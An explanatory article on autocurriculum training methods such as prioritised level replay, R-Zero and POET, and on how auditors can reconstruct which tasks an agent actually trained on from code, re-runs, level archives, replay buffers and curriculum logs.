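# Reconstructing and auditing what an agent was trained on when the training tasks were generated automatically

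## What is an autocurriculum, and what does it train on?

An autocurriculum is a way of training a machine-learning agent in which later tasks depend on how the agent did on earlier ones. The agent might be a simulated walker that learns to cross rougher and rougher ground, or a language model that practises on mathematics problems written by another model. People write the procedure that makes and picks the tasks, and the procedure builds the list of tasks during training. A second run from a different random seed would produce a different list. Anyone who later wants to know what the agent practised on has to work it out from the run's records, which is harder because "what it practised on" can mean several things.

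Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) coined the word "autocurriculum" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They used it for settings where groups of agents compete and cooperate, and solving one problem tends to create the next. Researchers now use the word more loosely. Samvelyan (2024) applies it generally to automatic curricula over a space of tasks, including those for a single learner, in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*.

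### From fixed tasks to chosen ones

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to collect more reward. One attempt is an episode. The sequence of observations, actions and rewards in an episode is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted, is the return. In the methods relevant here, the policy is a neural network, and the agent also learns a value estimate, which predicts the return still to come. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that turned out better than predicted more likely, and those that turned out worse less likely.

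Much of the research uses mazes. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, in which the agent sees only part of the grid at a time. The agent earns 1 − T/250 if it reaches the goal after T steps, and nothing if it has not arrived by step 250. An agent that trains on one fixed maze may memorize the route, so designers leave some features open, such as the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent. A level is a version of the maze in which every open feature has a value.

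The simplest way to vary levels is domain randomisation, which draws them from a fixed distribution. For the mazes, the sampler picks a number of blocks between 0 and 60 and scatters them. Many of the resulting mazes are poor training levels because the goal is either a few steps away or unreachable.

Unsupervised environment design, or UED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the fixed sampler with a teacher, a process that adapts the levels to the student, as the field calls the agent in training. The teacher needs some measure of which levels are worth the student's time. Most UED methods use regret, the gap between the best return that any policy could get on a level and the return that the student gets now:

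regret = V(best policy, level) − V(student, level)

where V is the expected return. A maze with a walled-off goal has zero regret, because even the best policy earns nothing there. A maze that the student has mastered has almost none either. High regret belongs to mazes that are solvable but that the student still fails. There is also a theoretical attraction: if teacher and student reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing alone, the student's policy makes its worst-case regret as small as possible.

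Nobody knows the best achievable return on any given maze, so the methods estimate it, and Samvelyan warns that bad estimates can lead the teacher to choose levels where the student fails only because of randomness. A rival measure, learnability, doesn't require knowing the best return. If p is the student's success rate on a level, learnability is p(1 − p), which is zero when the student always or never succeeds and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked how well the usual regret scores track success rate and learnability. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the finding as showing that the common estimates follow success rate rather than true regret. A column headed "regret" in a training log may therefore not measure regret.

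### One round of prioritised level replay

Many later systems build on prioritised level replay (PLR), introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020). PLR stores levels that looked useful and returns to them. The store is a level archive, which papers usually call a level buffer. With an archive of limited size, one round goes as follows.

1. The algorithm flips a weighted coin to decide whether to generate a new level or replay a stored one.
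2. If the coin says "generate", the algorithm draws a random level. If it says "replay", the algorithm draws one from the archive, favouring levels with high scores and levels that the student has not played for a long time.
3. The student plays an episode on the level with its current policy, which yields a trajectory.
4. The algorithm computes a score from the trajectory. In the original version this is the average size of the error in the student's value estimate.
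5. A new level enters the archive if there is room or if its score beats the lowest one there, in which case the lowest-scoring level drops out. For a replayed level, the new score overwrites the old.
6. The training algorithm uses the trajectory to update the student's weights.

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that implementations usually run step 3 on a batch of levels in parallel. The 2020 version had no step 5 in this form. It trained on a finite set of levels, 200 per game in its main experiments, and kept a score for every level the student had visited. Eviction was added when the generator could produce unlimited levels.

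The score in step 4 measures prediction error, which stays large on mazes the student solves only some of the time, so PLR prioritizes those mazes. The error is small on mazes the student has mastered, because its value estimate correctly predicts success. It also soon becomes small on mazes far beyond the student's ability, because the student gets zero every time and the estimate learns to predict zero.

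The draw in step 2 mixes two probabilities:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) · P(by score) + ρ · P(by staleness)

The score part depends on rank. In the simplest setting, the level with the highest score gets weight 1, the next gets 1/2, and the next 1/3. The staleness part grows with the number of episodes since the student last played the level. For example, an archive might hold three mazes, ranked first, second and third by score, which the student last played 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago. With ρ at 0.3, their chances of being picked are 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. The third maze is more likely to be picked than the second, despite its lower score, because the student played it less recently. The scores alone are therefore not enough to work out how often the student played each level.

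PLR keeps the maze and has the student attempt it again with its current policy. This is easy to confuse with experience replay, an older technique that keeps the states, actions and rewards from past attempts in a replay buffer and trains on them again.

In the original method, the student learns from every episode, on both new and replayed levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) changed step 6. In its method, robust PLR, the student still plays each newly generated level and the algorithm still scores it, but only episodes on replayed levels update the weights.

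A proof motivated removing the updates on new levels. At equilibrium, the worst-case regret of a student that also learns from random levels can exceed the optimum by as much as 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where B⁺ and B⁻ bound the possible returns and p is the probability of replay. For mazes, with returns between 0 and 1, a replay probability of one half makes this 1, which guarantees nothing. Removing the updates on new levels closes the gap. The proof does not show that training ever reaches the equilibrium, so the experiments are stronger evidence. In a car-racing simulator with the replay rate at one half, robust PLR beat the original on replicas of 20 Formula One tracks, with half as many weight updates. This matters for an audit because about half of what that student drove through in training had no direct effect on its weights.

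PAIRED, introduced in the original UED paper by Dennis and colleagues, is related to PLR but gets its levels from a generator that is itself trained. A second student, the antagonist, plays the same levels as the main student. The generator's reward is the antagonist's return minus the main student's, so an unsolvable level gives the generator no reward. PAIRED keeps no archive, and the student trains on whatever the generator currently produces.

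ACCEL, the method of Parker-Holder and colleagues, keeps robust PLR's archive and adds an editing step. After the student trains on a replayed maze, the algorithm makes a few small changes to the maze, such as adding a block or moving the goal. The student then plays the edited maze without being updated, and the algorithm stores the maze if its score is high. Edits accumulate over generations. In the maze runs, the generator proposed only empty rooms, but by its 63rd generation one lineage had become a maze that the final checkpoint of the student could handle and an early one could not.

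These methods date from 2020 to 2022, and current systems mostly recombine them. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* applies robust PLR and ACCEL to pairs of an instruction and a level. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) runs PLR over episodes simulated by a learned world model, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses PLR's priorities to decide which stored levels to replay.

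### Language models that write their own problems

The same idea is also used to train language models, where the tasks are questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes two copies of one base model. The proposer, called the Challenger in the paper, writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers them. Training alternates between the two.

First the solver's weights stay frozen while the proposer learns. For each question that the proposer writes, the solver produces ten answers. The most common answer stands in for the correct one, since no answer key exists, and the share of answers that match it, p̂, sets the proposer's reward:

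reward = 1 − 2 · |p̂ − 1/2|

A question earns the full reward of 1 when five of the ten answers match, and 0 when all ten match. The procedure then subtracts a penalty for near-duplicates in proportion to their share of the batch.

Training then switches to the solver. The frozen proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions, the solver answers each ten times, and a filter keeps the questions for which three to seven of the answers match. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the earlier majority and 0 for any other. The main experiments ran this cycle three times. Without the filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning tests was 26.69 instead of 31.15.

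R-Zero's reward and learnability both peak at one half, but learnability uses the success rate, while p̂ measures only how often the solver agrees with itself. If the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, the filter discards the question as too easy.

Later systems vary nearly every part of this loop. Absolute Zero, as described in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), uses a single model to both propose and solve tasks, and checks the answers by running code. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* keeps the proposer frozen and adapts the tasks only by using the solver's results to choose among the proposer's rewrites. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer some human-written examples and filters both synthetic and human questions for medium difficulty. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the loop outside mathematics, to agents that answer questions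 with a search engine.

### Proposed, selected, trained on

Suppose a robust PLR run generates three mazes in a row. Maze A is a nearly empty room. Maze B has 30 blocks and one winding route, which the student finds about two times in three. Maze C has 55 blocks, which seal off the goal. The student plays each maze once, without an update. Its predictions are right for A and C but wrong for B, so only B enters the archive. Later the algorithm replays B twelve times. In four of these replays, the student uses all 250 steps without reaching the goal and earns nothing. In the other eight, it reaches the goal after 50 steps and earns 0.8.

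The generator proposed tasks A, B and C once each, and one of the three is impossible. The curriculum selected only B for training. The experience that changed the student's weights was twelve trajectories through B, with 1,400 steps in total, 1,000 of them from the four failures. If the student turned left at the first junction every time, the right-hand half of B played no part in training, even though the archive holds the whole layout.

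The gap between proposed and selected tasks can be very large. In the default set-up of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which draws instructions and levels independently, only 2.7% of the proposed pairs are solvable. A typical unsolvable pair combines an instruction to open a red door with a level that has no doors. In the archives of robust PLR and ACCEL, the solvable share rises towards 100%. Someone who resampled the generator to learn what those agents had trained on would wrongly conclude that they had trained mostly on unsolvable tasks. That conclusion would be correct for the agent trained by domain randomisation, which solved almost nothing. When the researchers restricted instructions to objects present in the level, 83.4% of pairs became solvable and domain randomisation caught up, which is good evidence that selection had made the difference.

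In R-Zero, the 8,000 candidates are the proposed tasks, and the questions that survive the filter are the selected ones. R-Zero trains the solver with group relative policy optimisation, which *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes. The solver gives several answers to a question, and each answer's effect on the solver's weights depends on how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If every answer earns the same reward, the question gives the solver no learning signal that time, even though it is in the training file.

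The answer that the solver is rewarded for matching also matters. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of three rounds and compared the majority answers with GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct. Agreement fell from 79% to 69% to 63%. By the third round, the solver was rewarded for an answer that GPT-4o rejected on more than a third of the sampled questions. Dineen and colleagues kept the same difficulty window but rewarded the solver for matching the proposer's answer. The same question could therefore pass the filter in both set-ups but train the solver towards different answers.

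## Can the training distribution be read off the code and settings?

The audit that takes the least work uses no records of the run. The auditor reads the code of the generator and the selection rule, looks up the settings, and works out what the student must have trained on. This works well for domain randomisation, because anyone can run the fixed sampler again to get mazes from the same distribution. The auditor still won't know which corridors the student walked down, since that depends on the student's policy.

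An auditor can learn much less from the code when training used PLR. In the car-racing simulator in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, tracks drawn at random have average complexity and few sharp turns. Robust PLR uses the same random generator but selects the most challenging tracks, which look more like circuits that people design. The auditor needs the tracks' scores to know which ones were selected, and those scores come from the student.

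### Two updates that feed each other

Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, write the process as a pair of updates, one for the student and one for the curriculum:

w_{k+1} = U(w_k ; D_k)

p_{k+1} = C(p_k , H_{k+1})

Here w_k stands for the student's weights at round k, and p_k for the probability of each level at that round. D_k is the batch of trajectories the student produces by playing levels drawn from p_k. H_{k+1} is the history the curriculum uses, such as returns, success rates and level scores.

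The code gives the auditor U and C, and usually the starting values. But p_1 depends on H_1, which can only be obtained by having the first student play the first levels. Then p_2 depends on how the updated student did, and so on for each later round. No formula gives the result for round 10,000 directly, so someone has to run the whole loop. Under domain randomisation, the second line reduces to p_{k+1} = p_k, which is why reading the sampler was enough.

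The code limits which levels could appear in training. For example, if neither the generator nor any editing step can place a second goal, no student trained on a maze with two goals. An auditor can use the code to rule out such levels, but not to determine how often the possible levels occurred.

### One selection rule, two learners

If the loop matters in practice, the same rule should produce different curricula for different learners. Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared two learners under an unchanged PLR rule in Kinetix, a simulator whose levels are two-dimensional physics puzzles built from polygons, circles, joints and thrusters. Its Small levels have at most 7 shapes, 1 joint and 1 thruster, and its Large levels have at most 16 shapes, 6 joints and 2 thrusters. Each run lasted two billion environment steps, with five random seeds per learner.

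The researchers mainly wanted to know whether students stay able to learn under such curricula. In the baseline runs, the student's weights kept growing, and on Large levels its value estimates became worse at distinguishing good situations from bad ones. For the second, stabilised learner, they changed the part of the network that estimates value in two ways. The algorithm clipped that part's weights to a fixed range after every update, and the network predicted probabilities over 51 bins of value instead of a single number. The generator, selection rule, architecture and number of steps stayed the same.

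The stabilised learner's priority scores were lower at all three sizes. Learnability stayed about the same on Small levels, rose on Medium ones, and fell late in training on Large ones. Episodes became shorter, mostly on Small and Medium levels. The structure of the replayed levels changed much less. Shape counts were similar, joint counts were similar or somewhat higher, and thruster counts changed only moderately.

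So an auditor with only the code could not have said how hard the levels were for the student, because that differed between two runs of the same rule. It is less certain that the levels themselves differed, because all three measures that changed depend on the student as well as the level. A student with better value estimates produces lower scores even on identical levels, and since this PLR set-up selects by rank, a uniform fall in scores would not change the selection. The paper's appendix defines episode length on hand-designed test levels and on random levels from the generator, so shorter episodes may mean only that the student finished sooner.

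Because the counts were stable, an auditor who wanted to know roughly how many parts the training levels contained could have measured only one learner's run and applied the answer to the other's. I would not generalize much from this, though. The size limits allow some counts to vary very little, since a Small level has either one thruster or none. Two levels with seven shapes each can also differ completely in what the student has to do. The evidence comes from only one simulator and one training algorithm.

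The settings put the probability of replay at 0.5 and have the student learn from both new and replayed levels. Once the archive had filled enough for replay to begin, about half of the training levels came straight from the generator, and an auditor could resample that half. The other half came from an archive of 4,000 levels that the student's own scores had shaped. The scoring rule is also hard to determine from the paper, because the main text describes priorities based on positive errors in the value estimate, while the settings list a different score, based on the best return seen so far on the level.

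An auditor also can't infer what the rule did from its purpose. PLR is meant to favour levels that the student can learn from, but on Large levels the baseline runs kept giving high priority to levels with low learnability, which the student rarely solved.

### When a skewed selection changes the best policy

An unknown skew in the levels can be harmless or serious, depending on which feature it affects. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, named the problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. It is a mismatch between the levels that a curriculum selects and those that the agent will meet in use. To see when it matters, they wrote the value of a policy π, given everything the agent has seen and done so far (τ), as a sum over the possible settings θ of the level:

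V(π | τ) ∝ Σ_θ P(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ)

The curriculum changes only P(θ), the frequency of each setting. If the agent's observations leave just one setting possible, that setting's frequency doesn't affect which policy is best. A driver who can see ice should brake for it, however common ice was in training. If the agent cannot tell which setting it faces, P(θ) acts as its prior, so a skewed curriculum teaches it a skewed prior. The paper uses the term "aleatoric" for features that the agent cannot determine from its observations.

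The argument assumes that the curriculum gives some probability to every setting the agent will meet later. It also applies only to the best possible policy, and a real network may do badly on levels with visible features it rarely saw in training. Over-selecting some levels can even be desirable, such as those where pursuing the wrong goal reduces the agent's reward.

In the paper's first experiment, an example of the hidden case, an agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and in the last room eats either an apple or a banana. Nothing in the level shows which is correct. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, and the banana is correct in the other 30% and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana averages 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, against 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the apple. If a curriculum raises the share of apple levels to 80%, the apple averages 2.4 in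 training and the banana 2.0, so the agent learns to prefer the apple, which is the worse choice in use. The apple has the higher average in training once its share of levels exceeds 10/13, or about 77%.

Across 200 million training steps and ten runs, domain randomisation levelled off at a return of about 1.0, because it rarely helped the student get through the rooms. Robust PLR did worse. Its curriculum kept changing which fruit was more often correct, so the student's best choice kept changing too. The best method, which the paper calls naive grounding, let the curriculum choose the rooms but drew the correct fruit at its true 70:30 rate.

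Naive grounding gives up control of the hidden feature, which is a loss if the student needs extra practice with a rare hazard. The paper's correction, SAMPLR, keeps that control by running two simulators. The first holds the situation that the curriculum selected, such as a car on an icy track. At each step, the second copies the car's physical state and redraws the ice based on the true ice rate and what has happened so far. The student chooses its action from what it observes in the first simulator, but learns from the reward and next state that the action produces in the second. This lets it practise on difficult tracks while learning from outcomes that follow the true odds. The method requires a simulator that can reset to any state and designers who know the true distribution.

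The main test used car racing with invisible black ice. Under the true distribution, about 6% of track tiles were icy on average. Students trained for 5 million steps and then drove replicas of Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average returns and standard errors over ten runs.

| Ice on the test circuits | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
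| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |

On the true distribution, robust PLR scored below domain randomisation, but the gap is small relative to the errors. The 75-point gap between robust PLR and naive grounding is more convincing, since those two methods differ only in how they choose the ice. SAMPLR matched naive grounding on ordinary circuits and did much better on very icy ones.

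The direction of the skew is the most informative part for an audit, because a reader of the code could easily have guessed the opposite. The paper introduces the problem with a driver who becomes too cautious because the curriculum selects ice too often, but in the experiment, robust PLR showed its students less ice than domain randomisation did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, and regret grows with the returns available. For a hidden feature like ice, the auditor also needs the actual frequency, since a few percentage points can change which policy is best.

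### Running the training again

If the curriculum can't be worked out without running the training loop, an auditor could run the loop again. The developers would save the code, settings, random seeds and starting weights, and anyone could use them to regenerate the curriculum. The developers could then keep a few files instead of the logs of a long run, but regenerating the curriculum would mean repeating the training.

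The same code can give slightly different results because of rounding. Computers round after almost every operation, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip and the software version, and sometimes from one run to the next.

In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) measured how much uncontrolled randomness changes a training run. They trained agents on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps, with five runs for each setup. When they controlled every source of randomness, all five runs gave identical scores throughout. When they allowed only the GPU's arithmetic to vary, the final scores had a standard deviation of 12.41% of the mean. These agents behaved identically for tens of thousands of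 steps, until a rounding difference grew large enough to change an action, and from then on they collected different experience. The fully controlled program also gave different learning curves on two different machines.

An autocurriculum adds another way for small differences to grow. If the first two of the three stored mazes in the earlier PLR example had nearly equal scores, a last-digit difference could swap their ranks. The chance of picking the first maze would then fall from 0.41 to 0.22, and the chance of picking the second would rise from 0.28 to 0.47. The re-run would soon train on different mazes, and both its student and its archive would drift away from the originals.

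Language-model training is just as sensitive. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and measured how often it admitted that an attempt had failed. Five repeats with identical software and the same type of GPU matched bit for bit, so exact repetition is possible. The researchers then changed only how the software divided each batch for processing, which would have no effect if the arithmetic were exact. Across six ways of dividing it, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 19% to 85%, and the share of puzzles solved from 33% to 46%. On another type of GPU, the model's answers were different from the first training step onward. All six runs used the same schedule of puzzles, but in an autocurriculum the differences in success rate would have changed the puzzles too.

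When the training data is fixed, a re-run can recover the training distribution even if it fails to reproduce the model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports two attempts to repeat the first training stage of a 150-million-parameter model with the original seed, code and settings. The two new runs differed from each other about as much as one of them differed from the original. They still reproduced the order of the training data exactly, because that order did not depend on the model.

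In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) built a training run that outsiders can repeat exactly, even on different hardware. They forced every sum into a fixed order, made the random numbers independent of the machine, and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Training cost about five times as much as with optimised standard software. An auditor can load the checkpoint from step 50,000, regenerate the next batch from the seed and the list of source texts, and check that step alone. To do the same for PLR, the auditor would also need the archive, the scores, the time since each level's last use and the state of the random-number generator at step 50,000. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for verifying training, also needs saved starting states and batches to repeat short stretches of a run, so in both cases re-running depends on records it was supposed to replace.

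*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes another way to get identical results from two machines. The trainer computes in higher precision than the model needs and logs which way it rounded in borderline cases, and the auditor then rounds the same way. The results matched exactly across three types of GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. This method also requires a log from the original run, and both tests used fixed data.

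Many teams don't aim for exact repetition. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with every seed fixed but without strict determinism, which its researchers estimated would make training three to five times slower. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) warns that IsaacGym, a physics simulator that runs on GPUs, may not repeat exactly on another system even with a fixed seed. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists a case in which reward curves from the same seed diverged between versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 of a library for running language models.

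Ten inexact re-runs would still show how much the curriculum varies from run to run. If the number of shapes per level barely changed across the ten, the original run probably had similar numbers. The re-runs could not show whether, or how often, the original student met some rare kind of level, and they would take about ten times as much compute as the original training.

### When another model writes the tasks

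If a language model wrote the questions, reconstructing them also requires the model to produce the same output again. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that this is possible on Nvidia hardware without slowing the model down, as long as the software avoids one class of operations whose order can vary. The operator must record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was split across chips, the software versions and the sampling settings. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list, including the exact bytes of the prompt, the state of the cache and the other requests that the server processed in the same batch. Even with all of these on record, an exact match can fail if an operation is nondeterministic or if the hardware and software are not equivalent.

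In R-Zero the proposer is also being trained, so a re-run needs its weights from every round. A re-run is even harder for a team that buys its questions from an outside company's model, because the team normally has no copy of the weights and cannot tell which other requests shared the server, and the company may later withdraw the model. Saving each question as it arrives avoids these problems, and the text takes up very little space.

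## What do archives, buffers and logs keep, and what do they lose?

Most training programs save some of their tasks or episodes because the algorithm reuses them. PLR keeps levels to replay them, and Absolute Zero keeps puzzles to show the model as examples. Auditors usually find these files first. Because the files were saved for the algorithm rather than for an audit, they may not record how often the student trained on a task, or whether it trained on it at all.

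### Level archives

PLR's archive holds a limited number of levels, each with its latest score and the time of its last replay. The version in which Jiang and colleagues estimate regret from the student's best return so far must also store that return for each level.

A full archive drops its lowest-scoring level to make room for a new one, so levels that the student has mastered disappear. In the earlier example, the student trained on maze B twelve times. If it goes on to solve B every time, B's score falls and a newer maze takes B's place. The archive then has no record that B ever changed the student's weights. A copy from the end of the run mostly contains levels that the student could solve only some of the time at that stage. An auditor can't learn from it what the student practised in the first half of training. For the levels that remain, the archive records the latest score but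 not the number of replays. Each score dates from the last time the student played that level, so the scores describe the student at different points in training.

A level's presence in the archive doesn't prove that the student trained on it either. In robust PLR, a new level enters after an episode that doesn't update the student's weights, so the student never trains on it if a better level replaces it before its first replay or the run ends first. Original PLR trains the student on every new level, including those that score too low to enter the archive, which leave no record. Robust PLR is easier to audit in this respect because every level that updated the student was in the archive at the time. Regular copies of its archive would miss only the levels that entered and left between two copies.

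Methods also differ in which levels they delete. The method in *Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) deletes the level with the lowest chance of replay, which depends partly on how much the level differs from the others. It measures this difference by comparing what the current student sees and does on each level. A hard level can be deleted because it resembles another hard level, so its absence doesn't mean that the student had mastered it.

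An auditor should also check that the file contains enough to rebuild each level. Li and colleagues point out that terrain in BipedalWalker, a simulator of a two-legged walker, is generated partly at random, so two levels with nearly identical parameters can look very different. An auditor who had only the parameters could generate terrain of the same kind, but not the exact terrain the student crossed.

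### Archives with family trees

POET, an older method that also trains walkers on obstacle courses, solves this problem by saving a random seed with every course. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes each course with a short list of numbers, such as the ranges of stump heights and gap widths. The program draws the actual stumps and gaps from those ranges. Anyone with the numbers, the seed and the same generator code can rebuild the course exactly.

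POET maintains a population of courses, each with its own student. To make a new course, the program takes one on which the student scores at least 200, changes some of its numbers and picks a new seed. It rejects the new course if the score on it is below 50 or above 300, which suggests that the course is too hard or too easy. When the population is full, the program removes the oldest course, whether or not its student has mastered it. According to *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), the removed course goes into an inactive archive, which the program checks to avoid inventing the same course again. The sequence of courses therefore survives, unlike in PLR.

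Enhanced POET also keeps retired students, because it measures a course's novelty by how the course ranks all the students, past and present. An auditor could therefore put an old student back on any course and watch what it does. The researchers also drew a family tree of the first 100 courses in a run, which requires knowing each course's parent.

But the family tree does not give any student's training history, because students can move between courses. POET regularly tests whether a student from another course does better than a course's current student, and if so, replaces the current student with a copy of the better one. A student that learned to jump wide gaps on one course might then take over a course with tall stumps. It would have trained on gaps even if none of the stump course's ancestors had any. To trace a student's training, the auditor needs a log of these transfers and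 their times.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model invents tasks for a simulated robot. The archive has no size limit and keeps failed tasks as well as learned ones. Each entry contains an English description and the code that runs the task, including the reward function. An auditor can therefore read exactly which behaviour earned reward, information that a maze layout or a list of stump heights would not provide.

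OMNI-EPIC also has separate ancestries for tasks and for weights. When the language model writes a new task, its prompt contains several similar earlier tasks, and the published maps of the runs link the new task to those. The student starts from the weights of a policy that succeeded on the most similar earlier task. In one run, the model combined a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments into a bridge with both, and the student for the new bridge started from the moving-segments policy. The gap bridge contributed to the student's weights only if that policy had itself started from the gap-bridge policy, so the links don't show whether the student had practised on both older bridges.

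If the student fails, the language model changes the task, for example by simplifying the world or rewriting the reward, and the student tries again. The task enters the archive once the student has learned it or the attempts have run out. The student also trained on the earlier versions, so an auditor needs those too. The program discards tasks that the model classifies as uninteresting and tasks whose code still fails to run after five corrections. No student trained on these, so they matter only to someone studying the generator.

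The labels "learned" and "failed" are uncertain because code written by the language model determines whether the student succeeded. In a study with 50 participants, the code's results matched people's judgements 72.7% of the time. A large archive also doesn't prove that any training took place. Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 iterations without training a student, and assumed that each task could be learned, because they wanted to show the variety of tasks with less compute. They also did shorter runs with real training, and the one they describe in most detail had 16 learned tasks and 6 failures.

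### Replay buffers

A replay buffer stores the student's experience, so it can show things that a list of levels cannot, such as whether the student ever entered the right-hand half of maze B.

The buffer usually has a fixed size, commonly one million steps, and new steps overwrite the oldest. In a run of two billion steps, a buffer of that size would end up holding the last 0.05% of training. A standard buffer also has no field for the level, because the learning algorithm doesn't need one. If the student sees only part of the maze at a time, an auditor may be unable to tell which maze a step came from. Adding a level number would take a few bytes per step.

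Many autocurriculum methods have no replay buffer because they use on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common of these, collects a batch of steps, trains on it a few times and then discards it.

A buffer's name may not show whether the student trained on its contents. In Li and colleagues' method, the program empties the "trajectory buffer" every round and refills it by having the current student play all the archived levels. It uses these episodes to compare levels, not to train the student. The buffer covers every archived level regardless of how much the student trained on each, so treating it as a sample of the training experience would give the wrong proportions.

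### Task buffers in self-play

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on programming puzzles that the model writes itself. A puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to work out the output from the program and input, a suitable input from the program and output, or the program from several input-output examples. The training code keeps a separate buffer for each of these three types of puzzle.

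A proposed puzzle enters the buffer if its code runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output twice. This includes puzzles that earn the proposer no reward because the solver always or never gets them right. The method has no step that removes puzzles later. The buffer therefore gives an auditor a full list of the valid puzzles, which is much more than PLR's archive offers, but it omits the invalid ones.

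The solver attempts all the valid puzzles from the current step, so it normally trains at least once on each valid puzzle that the model proposes during training. It may never train on a given seed puzzle. The model generates the seed puzzles before training begins, while its weights are fixed, and fills each buffer with four batches' worth, or 256 at the batch size of 64. Later, the solver gets a seed puzzle only if a step produces fewer than 64 valid puzzles of that type and the program fills the gap with random picks from the buffer.

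Suppose that each of 100 training steps is four puzzles short. The buffer grows by 60 puzzles per step, so any given seed puzzle becomes less likely to be picked as training goes on. The solver would see only about one in five of the seed puzzles, and the others would stay in the buffer with nothing to mark them as unseen. Because the picks are random, the solver also attempts some later puzzles several times, and the stored puzzles don't include a count of attempts.

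A puzzle that the solver never attempts can still affect training. The program puts randomly chosen puzzles from the buffer into the proposer's prompt as examples that new puzzles should differ from, and reuses stored programs to make puzzles of the third type. To tell these uses apart, the auditor needs a log of what the program drew from the buffer and why.

Puzzles that earned the proposer nothing are also worth keeping, because they can still change the solver's weights. R-Zero compares the solver's answers only with others to the same question, but Zhao and colleagues compare each answer with the average for all puzzles of that type. If the solver fails one puzzle every time but solves others of that type, its answers to the failed puzzle score below the average, and training makes them less likely.

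### Curriculum logs

A curriculum log records the teacher's choices in order. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe theirs in unusual detail in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*. They trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 67 achievements, such as making an iron pickaxe or reaching a deeper floor. Fixed rules determine what the agent practises. After a short initial phase, training runs for 151 sessions. In each session, the agent practises up to 15 tasks, each aimed at one achievement, along with the "anchor", the ordinary game from its normal start.

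The paper describes most fully the logs of three runs in which the researchers had switched off two parts of the method, adaptive difficulty and head starts based on the student's earlier progress. For each run, they kept the task list and selection probabilities for all 151 sessions. The logs also contain 37, 39 and 55 "parking" events, in which the rules set a task aside, and 32, 35 and 51 "revisits". In one run, for instance, the program parked an iron-armour task in session 37 and revisited it in session 47. The student may still have practised the task in between, because the selection rule doesn't exclude tasks that are parked in the ordinary way. An auditor could find out only from the session lists.

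The records of the main runs have more gaps. They include every session's tasks, but success rates and difficulty settings for only 16 of the 151 sessions. They do show how many of the possible tasks were practised. In the first run, 132 of the 191 tasks were selected at least once.

Zhu and colleagues report that in each of the three fully logged runs, the anchor had an average share of 0.2053. This follows from the settings. The first session contained only the anchor, and each of the other 150 gave it a share of 0.20:

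(1 + 150 × 0.20) / 151 = 0.2053

The figure is the same for all three runs because it describes what the program was set to do. The anchor's actual share of training could differ for several reasons.

The shares divide up 1,024 parallel copies of the game. A 20% share would be 204.8 copies, so the program has to round. Before rounding, it doubles the weight of certain tasks and then rescales all the weights to sum to one. If it doubled the weights of five of fifteen equally weighted tasks, the anchor's share would fall from 20% to about 16%.

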